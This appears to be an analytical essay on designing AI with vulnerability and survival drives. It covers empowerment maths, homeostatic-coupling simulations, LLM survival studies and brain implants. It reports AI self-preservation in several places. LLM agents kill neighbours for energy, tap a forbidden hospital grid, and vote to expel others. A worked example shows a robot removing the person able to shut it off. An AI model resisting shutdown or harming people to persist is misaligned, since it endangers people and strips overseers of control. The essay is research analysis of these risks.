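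Real robots may not be mortal in this sense. If a company backs up a robot's software every night, a robot whose body is destroyed loses only what changed since the last backup. In an interview for Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio said that anyone can unplug a robot or take an axe to it, but that humans have "a different kind of vulnerability" because they get hungry and thirsty, grow up, decline and die. Asked whether engineers could program decay into a robot, he said that they could. They would then give up backups, one of the main advantages of software, for a moral benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated.

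The third step doesn't follow from the first two alone. A rusting iron bridge also drifts towards a state it can't leave, but it does nothing to prevent this. Animals look after themselves because evolution removed the ones that didn't. Christov-Moore and colleagues follow Spinoza in treating the drive to persist as fundamental to embodied agents, but somebody has to build that drive into a robot. Vulnerability then determines what the robot needs to protect, but doesn't supply the drive to protect it.

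Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent with this drive would also have something like feelings. The agent needs a model of the world that includes itself, because a plan that depends on a damaged arm may fail. When the model predicts that the agent's integrity is becoming more or less secure, the change counts as good or bad for the agent. A predicted threat to its integrity that it can't quickly resolve counts as stress, which signals the agent to revise its model, its policy or both. The researchers expect such agents to cope better with unfamiliar situations, because being vulnerable to damage also leaves them open to deep change.

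Damasio and colleagues contrast this with current AI, which they describe as brittle and mostly limited to short tasks. METR's measurements have since made the point about short tasks outdated, but the claim about care doesn't depend on it.

### How empowerment works

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment as a mathematical measure in 2005, and Polani is a co-author of the 2025 paper. The empowerment of an agent in state s is the channel capacity between its actions and the states that follow:

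E(s) = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the agent's action and S′ is the state it ends up in. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that state, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty left once the action is known. The difference, I(A; S′), is how much an observer learns about the state from knowing the action. The maximum is taken over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions. Engineers use the same formula to calculate how much information a telephone line can carry, and here it measures how much can pass from the agent's action to the resulting state.

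If every action has one definite result, H(S′ | A) is zero and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach any of four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If it falls into a hole where every action has the same result, it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If a partner instead opens a locked door to four more rooms, the robot can reach eight, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

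Empowerment depends on control as well as the variety of outcomes. If the robot's steering breaks, so that it ends up in one of four rooms at random whatever it tries, four outcomes are still possible. But its actions no longer affect which one occurs, so its empowerment is zero.

An agent can use empowerment as a guide by calculating it for each state it might move to and preferring the state where it is highest. Its choice depends heavily on how far ahead it calculates. If a robot at the edge of a cliff considers only the next step, going over counts as one more available outcome, but a longer calculation shows that the fall would leave it with no options.

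The partner's value depends on what the robot can do without help:

| Robot | Outcomes alone | Outcomes with the partner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot open the door | 4 (2 bits) | 8 (3 bits) | 1 bit |
| Can open the door itself | 8 (3 bits) | 8 (3 bits) | 0 bits |
| Cannot open the door, but has 1,020 outcomes elsewhere | 1,020 (9.994 bits) | 1,024 (10 bits) | 0.006 bits |

A robot that can open the door itself gains nothing from the partner's help. Even one that can't gains little if it can already do a thousand other things, because each additional bit requires twice as many outcomes.

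The move from self-maintenance to empowerment also removes the point at which the agent has enough. An animal stops being hungry once it has eaten enough, but having more options always gives a higher empowerment score. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which Man and Damasio cite, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AIs with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He described this as a tendency to guard against, but the 2025 design would make something close to it the agent's central aim. A robot that only kept its battery between 40% and 80% would be less capable, but probably safer.

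### Other agents as part of the self

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that one agent can gain options by reducing another's. They argue that restricting others is usually a poor long-term strategy, because agents who pool their resources and knowledge can reach futures that none could reach alone. An agent that expects to depend on others has a reason to keep them healthy and able to act. Christov-Moore and colleagues call this reason instrumental, meaning that the agent helps others as a way to ensure its own survival.

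Christov-Moore and colleagues also suggest that an agent may come to treat another agent as part of the self it maintains, if the other is reliable enough. Agents don't fully control or understand even their own bodies, so the boundary between self and world depends partly on what an agent can reliably predict and coordinate with. They point to the way social animals quickly identify with others that imitate them or move in time with them.

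Something like this does happen between people who dance or row together. But an agent can include something in its self without caring about it for its own sake. A blind person's cane becomes part of the body in use, and its owner still replaces it when it breaks. If an agent includes others in its self because they are reliable, it might also try to make people more predictable, by learning their habits or equally by limiting what they can do.

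Reliability is an especially poor criterion for the jobs Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind, such as caring for old people. Someone with advanced dementia may be unpredictable, hard to coordinate with and unable to help the robot, so the argument gives the robot the least reason to care about the people who need care most.

### Four reasons to expect alignment

Christov-Moore and colleagues give four reasons why agents of this kind would be aligned with people. One is that experiencing irreversible loss should make the agents wary of drastic actions, even when the possible reward is large. This caution would be one of the agent's own motives, so it might persist in situations that no rule had anticipated. That would be valuable, since the worst things an AI could do are irreversible. But the agent learns to fear losing its own options, and a person's death, though irreversible, may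 not reduce them.

The next reason is the expanding self. Over a long enough period, an agent should come to treat the welfare of others as relevant to its own survival, and perhaps as part of it. This reason is stronger when the agent needs those others more.

Shared stress is the reason that comes closest to care. If another's distress disturbs the agent's own internal balance, the agent has a direct motive to help, whether or not helping ever brings it any other benefit. A design with this link is called *homeostatic coupling*, and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) is one of the papers that test it in simulation. The link would answer the worry about people with dementia, as long as the robot relieved its stress by helping them and not by switching off its microphone. But none of the five steps produces the link, so an engineer has to add it, and could perhaps add it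 to a machine with no body to protect. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* starts more directly, from innate human social and moral drives.

Finally, an embodied agent needs its surroundings to stay intact, while a program that optimises something abstract has no comparable need. This gives people some protection where their needs overlap with the machine's. For example, both might need a stable power grid. But a robot has no use for farmland or clean drinking water, and the moist air that suits people helps corrode its metal parts.

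Another benefit, and perhaps the one Christov-Moore and colleagues emphasize most, is that people could understand such machines. Everyone knows what it is to be at risk, so a robot's fear of damage would be easier to interpret than a wish to count sand. They are probably right. Understanding a robot would help people predict when it was likely to attack them, but it wouldn't prevent the attack.

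### When people stop being useful

A machine that cares for others only because they are useful loses its reason to care when they stop being useful. A dairy farmer similarly loses most of the reasons to keep cows healthy when they stop giving milk. The robot that needed a partner to open the door had a reason to protect that partner, but it loses that reason once it learns to use a key. This can happen without any malfunction, because it follows from the same calculation that made the robot helpful.

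As with Cruz's argument, the weakness matters most for the most powerful machines. Christov-Moore and colleagues limit their claim to settings where agents are "sufficiently interdependent", and they leave competition between agents to future work. The last row of the table shows how small the contribution from people could become, even if it never reached zero.

They can answer that an agent unable to foresee what it will need in the long run has a reason to keep potential partners around, even ones that seem useless now. This may be the best purely selfish reason a powerful machine could have for sparing humanity. But the machine could preserve the option of human help by keeping a few thousand people alive, with no regard for what they wanted, much as people store seeds in vaults.

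Designers could include people's options directly in the machine's aims. In 2017 Christoph Salge and Polani proposed that robots should protect the empowerment of the humans around them as well as their own, and Christov-Moore and colleagues cite that work. Such a robot would protect the options even of people who couldn't help it. But options are only part of what people value. Someone who is trying to stop drinking may ask a friend to lock up the whisky, and a robot that aimed only to protect that person's empowerment would try to give back the key.

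### Resistance to shutdown

The off switch is an obvious threat to an agent that tries to avoid terminal states. Suppose in the earlier example that the person who opens the door has a 10% chance of switching the robot off for good. If the robot leaves the person alone, it can expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 bits on average. If it gets rid of the person, it keeps only its four rooms, or 2 bits, so it does better to accept the risk. But if it can open the door itself, it does better to get rid of the person, because it then has the full 3 bits. In this simplified case, the robot accepts human oversight only while it needs human help.

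Threatening the machine would not solve the problem. Crable notes that an AI facing shutdown for bad behaviour might learn to evade detection, and that someone might have to switch off a large robot or a self-driving car by hand, perhaps too late. But Crable also contrasts AI with human sociopaths, who at least fear the consequences for themselves. A vulnerable machine would have that fear, which could make it behave better when it expected to be caught, but also hide its bad behaviour more carefully when it didn't.

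Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent with a motive to persist "might resist shutdown or correction", but they argue that an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, with no stake in it, may be more dangerous. They also think a vulnerable agent might accept correction more readily because its priorities would overlap with those of the people correcting it.

Bostrom's argument about self-protection partly supports this reply. If he is right, a powerful AI may resist shutdown whether or not anyone builds in a wish to survive, so the proposal adds less risk than it first appears to. It still adds some, because a machine that values its own survival above everything else would not let its owners scrap it for a better one. A machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand would let them replace it with a faster counter, since more sand would get counted.

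The reply also compares only two kinds of powerful machine, one with a stake in the world and one without. Developers could instead try to build an AI that cares about people but doesn't much mind whether it continues. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, or how to build an AI that cares about people and also wants to survive. But if the attempt failed, people would have a better chance of switching the AI off than if it had been built to want to survive.

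A being can have a stake in the world without caring about other people's welfare. People who start wars have mortal bodies and can feel pain too. Damasio believes that consciousness grows out of bodily feelings, but he told Nautilus that it "empowers you to behave well or badly". He thinks empathy comes naturally to people and that it is up to each person to cultivate it.

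## Simulated agents that must stay alive: when they help and when they attack

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite simulations to support their argument that vulnerable agents will come to care for others. In one, an agent feeds a starving partner, and in another, an agent opens a fence so that its pet can roam. These models are very small, but they let researchers remove one ingredient at a time and see whether the helping stops. Other researchers have used language models to control agents that die when they run out of energy, and some of those agents killed each other to get more.

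### Learning from hunger

In most reinforcement learning, a programmer decides what earns a reward, such as winning a game. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2011, the reward comes from changes in the agent's own condition. Each of the agent's internal variables, such as energy, has a set point, the level at which it should stay. The drive, D, measures how far the agent is from its set points, and the reward for each step is the fall in drive:

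r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

Dₜ is the drive before the step, Dₜ₊₁ is the drive after it, and β is a positive constant that sets the size of the rewards. If β is 1, a meal that lowers the drive from 3 to 1 earns a reward of 2, and becoming that hungry again gives a reward of −2. An agent already at its set point gains nothing by eating, so it can have enough, unlike an agent that always seeks more empowerment.

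### The agent with the food

In 1997 the primatologist Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys would share food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it. Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, who worked with Damasio on the design for soft robots, simulated this situation in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. One agent, the possessor, has food, while its partner has none and can do nothing to get it.

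Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, High energy has a 0.1 chance of falling to Low, and it then stays Low until the agent eats. The possessor can either EAT, which makes its own energy High, or PASS, which makes the partner's energy High. A run lasts up to 2,000 steps but ends early if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor:

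- *None*: the possessor cannot see the partner's energy, and only its own energy affects its reward.
- *Cognitive*: it can see the partner's energy, but its reward is the same as before.
- *Affective*: it cannot see the partner's energy, but the partner's drive counts as part of its own.
- *Full*: it can see the partner's energy, and the partner's drive counts as part of its own.

In the affective and full versions, the possessor's drive is

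D = D_self + w · D_partner

where w is the strength of the coupling. Yoshida and Man set it to 0.5, so that the partner's hunger counted half as much as the possessor's own.

They trained each version 20 times. Without coupling, the possessor rarely passed food and the runs stayed short, whether or not it could see that the partner was starving. With coupling, it learned to keep both agents alive for long periods. The affective possessor could not tell when its partner was hungry, so it passed food very often. The full possessor passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was Low.

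A short calculation shows why the coupling changes the choice. In this task the drive is −ln P, where P is a desirability that Yoshida and Man set to 0.95 for High energy and 0.05 for Low. An agent's drive is −ln 0.95 = 0.05 when its energy is High and −ln 0.05 = 3.00 when it is Low. Suppose the possessor is High and the partner is Low. If the possessor eats the food, it is certain to stay High, with a drive of 0.05. If it passes the food, it feeds the partner but has a 0.1 chance of becoming Low, so its expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00 = 0.35.

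| Action | Possessor's expected drive | Partner's drive | Total without coupling | Total with w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAT | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| PASS | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

A lower total is better, so the possessor should eat if there is no coupling and pass if w is 0.5. Passing raises the possessor's figure by about 0.3 and lowers the partner's by about 2.95, so it gives a lower total than eating whenever w is above 0.1. This illustration looks only one step ahead and is not a result from the paper, whose agents learned by trial and error over thousands of steps.

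If both agents are Low, the food would relieve either of them by the same amount, so a possessor that counts its partner's hunger at half (w = 0.5) will eat first. It would feed the partner first only if w were above 1. A robot built on this formula would need a value of w for the people around it, and nothing about the robot's own body determines what that value should be.

The uncoupled possessor did not learn to feed its partner, even though the run ended for both of them when the partner starved. Its reward depended only on changes in drive, so a possessor that was well fed when the run ended lost almost nothing. An agent with the goal of staying alive as long as possible, rather than just keeping its hunger down, would have had a selfish reason to keep this partner alive. That goal is closer to what Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind.

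### Carrying food and rescuing each other

In a second task, the possessor has to work to help. It moves along a row of five positions, with the food at the right end and the partner stuck at the left. Energy is now continuous, with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 with each meal, and the run ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

In this task, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, so severe hunger counts for much more than mild hunger. For example, a meal that takes an agent from −0.5 to −0.4 lowers its drive from 0.25 to 0.16. Yoshida and Man set β to 100, so that meal gives a reward of 9, while a meal that takes an agent from −0.1 to 0 gives only 1. With w at 0.5, a slightly hungry possessor would get 4.5 for feeding a very hungry partner and 1 for eating the food itself. Again, only the coupled possessors learned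 to carry food across.

The third task puts two agents in an open field where both can move, collect food and feed each other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can no longer move. At each step, each agent has a 0.0005 chance of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7 and immobilises it. The immobilised agent then loses 0.001 energy per step, so its partner has about 300 steps to bring it food before its energy reaches −1 and the run ends. Coupled agents learned to fetch food for an immobilised partner, but uncoupled agents did not.

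The field task is a fairer test of whether shared vulnerability leads to care. Yoshida and Man define vulnerability as a loop in which an agent in bad condition becomes worse at looking after itself. The first two tasks lack this loop, because a starving possessor can eat as easily as a full one. In the field, hunger can leave an agent helpless, and either agent may need rescuing. Vulnerability and mutual need still did not produce helping by themselves. But the agents were small networks that learned by trial and error, and better planners might have worked out that rescuing a partner now could save their own lives later.

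### Reading another agent's distress

In all of these tasks the simulation gave the possessor direct access to the partner's energy, either as something it could see or as part of its own drive. Animals have to judge one another's condition from outward signs. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent a kind of facial expression, five numbers that a fixed formula calculated from its energy. The possessor could sense its own energy, so it learned to infer that energy from its own expression. It then did the same with its partner's expression.

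In the grid task, pairs with a coupled possessor that had learned to read expressions lasted about 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average. Pairs whose possessor could read expressions but had no coupling lasted about 350 steps. An agent that starts at its set point and never eats reaches −1 after 333 steps, so the uncoupled possessors gave their partners almost no help.

Coupling also helped somewhat when the possessor had not learned to read expressions and used a random network to interpret them. Those pairs lasted about 1,100 to 1,600 steps, a result Yoshida and Man did not expect and could not fully explain.

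The method works because both agents produce their expressions by the same formula, but people and robots share no such formula. A robot that learned what its own signals mean when its battery runs low would have learned very little about why a patient has gone quiet. This could be a reason to give robots bodies very like human ones. But a robot could also learn about human distress from people's words and faces, as language models already do to some extent, and the uncoupled possessors show that an agent can read distress accurately without changing its behaviour.

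### What the coupling adds

In an earlier paper, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) conclude that helping seems to need some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis. They supplied that motivation in their simulations by setting w above zero. The possessor already had a reason to eat because its body was vulnerable, and this coupling added a reason to share.

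Coupling may sound deeper than an ordinary reward for helping, because the partner's hunger becomes part of the agent's own drive. In this model, however, the two are mathematically the same. Since the reward is the fall in total drive, it splits into two parts:

r = r_self + w · r_partner

The agent holding the food receives its own reward plus half of what its partner would receive. A designer could write that rule for an agent with no body. An agent with no needs of its own, driven only by its partner's hunger, would pass the food every time.

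In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) built a version that is harder to reduce to a bonus for helping. The partner's distress changes the agent's prediction of its own internal state, and the agent chooses the action with the best predicted state for itself. In a one-step version of the food task, the agent switches from eating the food to passing it when the coupling strength reaches about 0.91. That threshold is higher than the 0.1 in the worked example because the two models calculate drive differently and start from different energy levels.

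Helping left the agent in Sanyal's model with less energy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent finished with 0.54 if it passed the food to its partner and 0.79 if it ate the food itself. The partner finished with 0.44 if it received the food and 0.19 if it didn't. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal disconnected the coupling or gave it false information about the partner. The rest of the agent stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the coupling caused the helping.

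Sanyal also points out that an uncoupled agent in this model was bound to ignore its partner's condition, because it could see the condition but the information could not affect its choices. The experiment therefore cannot show that observation never leads to helping in a more complicated mind. Coupling does not guarantee a rescue either. In a longer task where the agent had to fetch food and carry it past a hazard, it saved its partner when staying alive took little energy, but when it took more, no coupling strength that Sanyal tried was enough.

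### Letting the pet out

The experiment with the pet comes closer to showing that concern for others can arise without a designer adding it. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to keep moving through as wide a variety of actions and situations as possible. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. At each step, the agent collects

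α · H(A | s) + β · H(S′ | s, a)

and it acts to make the total over the future as large as possible, with later steps counting for less. H is the same measure of uncertainty as in empowerment. The first term is high when the agent varies its actions, and the second when the results of its actions are hard to predict. The weights α and β say how much each counts, and this β has nothing to do with the one in homeostatic reward.

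An agent that seeks variety in its behavior avoids death without any reward for surviving, because death would end that variety. In one simulation, such an agent played a mouse and lured a cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it, sometimes clockwise and sometimes anticlockwise. An agent rewarded only for each step it stayed alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time.

In the experiment with the pet, the agent can open or close a fence by pressing a lever in one corner. When closed, the fence confines the pet, which moves at random, but the agent can still walk anywhere. With β at 0, the agent treats the lever as one more thing to do, and the fence is open about half of the time. With β at 1, the agent leaves the fence open nearly all the time so that the pet can roam, although the agent's own actions become less varied because it stops playing with the lever.

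The formula has no term for the pet's welfare, and Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the result as a basic form of altruism without any explicit concern for others. It is reasonable evidence that helping doesn't always require something like Yoshida and Man's coupling. But the result depends on the experimenters' decision to count the pet's location as part of the situation whose variety the agent seeks, and on their choice of β. With β at 0, the agent had no incentive to free the pet.

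The agent's goal is also different from the pet's welfare. A pet running in panic adds as much variety as one running happily, and a sleeping pet adds hardly any. In another of the simulations, agents with β above 0 could be drawn to a room where their movements had random results. An agent like this would have no reason to leave alone someone who wanted to sit and read.

### Language models in Sugarscape

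Unlike the agents in these experiments, which start with no knowledge of hunger or death beyond what their formulas reward, language models have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about both. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight language model agents into a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell in which simple agents compete for sugar.

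The agents live on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Standing still uses 1 unit of energy, moving uses 2, and reaching a food source adds 50. An agent can also give energy to a neighbour, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce offspring. It dies when its energy runs out. The agents received these rules but no instruction to survive. When food was plentiful, they gathered it and often shared it. In the experiment on population growth, which used only GPT-4o mini, the agents reproduced and their numbers grew exponentially.

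Masumori and Ikegami then tested the models under extreme scarcity. Two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food. Killing the other could keep an agent alive for at most 20 more steps, if it stood still. In some trials, the researchers added one sentence to the instructions telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

A separate test made the agent choose between obeying and surviving. The agent was told to fetch treasure from the north, but the only way there led through poison that the instructions described as deadly. In a version with a safe path, seven of the eight models obeyed every time, and GPT-4o mini obeyed half the time.

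| Model | Attacked when starving | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared when starving | Obeyed despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
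| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Some attackers explained themselves, including one that told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Many other pairs searched for food together until both died.

The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials where its rate was 83%, and in one of six where it was 17%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

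### Survival at people's expense

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) used a simulation to test whether 11 models would harm humans to stay alive, which Sugarscape can't show because it contains no people. Four copies of the same model had to survive for 13 turns, and each lost one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, give power to one another, or take 10 units at once from a forbidden grid. They were told that the grid supplied hospitals and homes and that using it would directly harm people.

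In the scarcest version, all four agents could survive if each took 2.5 units from the shared battery. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Gemini model hardly ever drew power from the grid, even when they were about to run out. Others tapped it when they already had enough power to last to the end, in one case up to 36 times in a single simulation. Scarcity made nearly half of the models behave substantially worse. Almost none of the models gave power to one another.

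Mohammadi and Yavari then added two internal variables, which they compare to guilt and satisfaction. Guilt rose when an agent used the forbidden grid, and satisfaction rose when it shared power or spent time with the others. Once a variable passed a threshold, the agent's next instructions included a description of the feeling. This reduced use of the grid by up to 54% and increased cooperation more than tenfold, although cooperation had started near zero. Some agents apologised and made amends without being told to.

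As with homeostatic coupling, the improvement came from something the designers added, in this case guilt for tapping the grid. The agents' need for power had given them no reason to spare the hospitals.

### Later experiments

Newer models have superseded all eight models in the Sugarscape study, so its attack rates are weak evidence about current AI. The most similar experiments from 2026 use different rules, and several use small or old models.

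Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues, in *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, ran GPT-4o mini agents in Sugarscape. They gave each agent a numerical "gene" and told the agents that the more two agents' genes differed, the more likely they were to fight. The difference explained less than 0.1% of the variation in decisions to attack. The agents attacked more often when they had more sugar than their target, even though they could not see how much the target had. They seem to have responded more to their own circumstances than to the disposition in their instructions.

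Instructions about goals had a much larger effect in *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026). Five small models lost energy for every word they generated, including their reasoning, and regained it by answering exam questions. An agent whose energy ran out stayed inactive until another agent donated some. All the agents had to survive, but in one condition their goal was to maximise their own energy, and in the other to maximise the group's total.

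In the main experiment, agents with the selfish goal never donated. With the group goal, one agent spent 29% of its turns donating, mostly to revive the two largest models, and some donors ran out of energy as a result. The agents were equally vulnerable in both conditions, so the difference in helping came from the one sentence that stated their goal. The group goal corresponds to w = 1 in Yoshida and Man's formula, because everyone's energy counts equally. When Hansen and colleagues gave agents an easy way to sabotage others' work, only one agent used it, four times.

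*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Five agents shared a lake, and each needed seven fish per round. In the harshest version, the lake could supply only 28 fish per round, enough for four agents. The agents could propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and some of these laws expelled a member.

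Seven of the eight models were more willing to vote for their own proposal when it would remove another agent than when it would remove them. One Qwen model voted for its proposal 85% of the time in the first case and 3% in the second. But agents approved their own removal anywhere from 2.5% to 91% of the time, depending on a single sentence added to the instructions. Reminders of a duty to the community made them much more willing to sacrifice themselves, but had much less effect on their willingness to sacrifice others.

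The same expulsion also passed more often when it would take effect only in some future crisis (55% of votes) than when the ballot named an immediate victim (8%). When Rehm gave the group a reserve of 100 units at the start, agents almost stopped proposing expulsions and shared out the reserve instead, which kept all five alive in 10 of 40 runs. For people who plan to build machines with needs, it may be more useful to make those needs easy to meet than to hope the machines behave well when their needs are hard to meet.

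Differences between models can also be very large. Fortune (2026) reported on simulated societies that the company Emergence AI planned to run for 15 days each. Claude's society was stable and had no crime, while Grok's had 183 crimes and died out within four days. Each model had only one simulation, so it is hard to know how much of the difference was luck.

### A drive or an imitation

Masumori and Ikegami describe their results as evidence of survival instincts, which they say the models absorbed from human writing. That writing includes plenty of advice on staying alive and many stories about what desperate people do to each other. A model that has learned to continue such texts may kill a starving rival because that is what usually happens in the stories. If so, it would be imitating a creature that wants to live without wanting to live itself.

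The table suggests that the models lack a general drive to survive, which should make each one protect itself from different kinds of danger. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed a starving neighbour in half of its trials but walked into the poison every time it was told to fetch the treasure. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave away energy that it needed to live, yet refused to enter the poison in most trials. Even that refusal may not come from a wish to live, because an agent that dies on the way can't bring back the treasure.

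The effects of framing also fit imitation, since one sentence can turn a survival story into a game or a story about duty. GPT-4o attacked less when the instructions mentioned a game, and Masumori and Ikegami suggest that it attacked in the original version because it took the danger seriously. That is possible, and people also behave differently in games. But mentioning a game made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Rehm's agents changed their positions on their own survival too easily for a strong drive to be the most likely explanation.

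A wider review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), was similarly cautious. It assessed 19 studies of properties that could make AI hard to control and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory, and the review covered only models released up to mid-2025.

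If a model controls real equipment and acts like a desperate survivor, it endangers the people in its way even if it is only imitating. Whether it is imitating matters more for prevention. Developers might be able to train a model not to play that role, or avoid putting it in situations that suggest it. A survival drive that was part of a machine's design would be present in every situation, and removing it would defeat the purpose of building such a machine.

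Damasio and his colleagues could also object that these language models were never vulnerable in their sense. A Sugarscape agent's energy is a number in its instructions. As the number falls, the model reasons as well as before, and when the agent dies, the model is unharmed. The attacks and the sharing are therefore weak evidence about whether a robot with a fragile body would attack others or be kind to them.

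Masumori and Ikegami have since worked with colleagues on agents that need more than simulated resources to survive. *OpenLife* connects a language model to the internet and a means of payment, and makes its continued operation depend on a budget. In the Sugarscape paper, Masumori and Ikegami suggest that such pressure to survive could keep AI aligned, because agents that respect society's values would receive more resources and support. Agents that need people's support to survive do have a reason to please them, but also to deceive them whenever that is easier.

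## Joining AI to human brains through implants and brain recordings

Engineers could connect a machine to human brains and rely on people's needs instead of giving the machine needs of its own. Elon Musk, the best-known supporter of this idea, founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain-computer interfaces and has presented its work as a way to keep AI aligned with people.

### Musk's argument for merging

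The argument is mainly about speed:

1. AI will think and communicate far faster than people do.
2. People take in a lot of information through their eyes but put out very little, because they have to speak or type it.
3. An AI that had to wait for human instructions at that speed would end up doing most things without them, so human wishes would matter less and less.
4. An implant would let information leave the brain much faster.
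5. With a fast enough link, the AI would work as part of the person and do what the person wants.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Musk said that for such an AI, talking to a human would be like talking to a tree.

The last step relies on a comparison between AI and parts of the brain. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, quotes the fullest account, which Tim Urban published in 2017 after talking to Musk. The limbic system, a set of structures deep in the brain, produces drives such as hunger, and the cortex does most of the thinking. People don't say "my limbic system is hungry", because both feel like parts of one self. Musk expects AI to become a "tertiary layer" that feels like part of the self too, so that if it solved a problem for you, you would feel that you had solved it.

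The comparison with the cortex and limbic system is attractive because the cortex is more intelligent but still works to satisfy the limbic system's drives. It does so because the two evolved together in one body and neither can survive without the other, not because the connection between them is fast. An AI that a company trained separately and attached later would have no such history. niplav objects that people who joined themselves to an unaligned AI would be joining a more intelligent agent with different goals, and that the limbic system is nothing like that.

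### What implants can do in late 2026

So far, Neuralink's implant is an experimental medical device. Vance's *The Merge* describes how Noland Arbaugh, who lost the use of his limbs in a 2016 accident, became the first person to receive it on 28 January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads lined with electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. Before that, he tapped a screen with a stick held in his mouth. With the implant, he can move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

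Other patients have followed. UCLH (2026), a London hospital group, reports that seven people received the implant there between October and December 2025. In November 2026, Neuralink announced that US regulators had approved LINK, which the company calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface. A pivotal trial is a late-stage study meant to provide the evidence needed to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible for LINK. The company has not said how many people it will recruit or how long the trial will last.

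Some brain implants detect the movements a person intends to make and turn them into commands for a computer. This can change the life of someone who can't move. But the commands are the same ones other people send with a mouse or keyboard, so they carry no more information about the user's values.

Neuralink's best-funded new competitor is Merge Labs, which raised $252 million in January 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces* names OpenAI as the lead investor, although OpenAI did not disclose how much it invested. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. In a 2017 blog post called "The Merge", Altman wrote that merging with machines was probably the best outcome people could hope for.

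OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives more ordinary reasons for the investment: brain-computer interfaces would give people a more direct way to express their intentions, and AI would help interpret weak and noisy signals. Merge Labs wants to combine biology, devices and AI to reach "much higher bandwidth", meaning more information could pass in a given time. It describes its long-term mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* describes the company as still in an early research phase and focused on methods that need no surgery.

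Present implants reach very little of the brain. According to Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of it, which is enough to steer a cursor but not to follow thoughts that involve many regions. Aleph is developing a rival technology that sends ultrasound through the intact skull to track blood flow. In June 2026 it published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain. Reading thoughts from changes in blood flow would be much harder.

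### How fast people can send information

Speech carries about 39 bits per second across many languages. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, surveys a wide range of human activities and finds a typical rate of about 10 bits per second. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the lower figure counts only the choices that change the outcome of a task.

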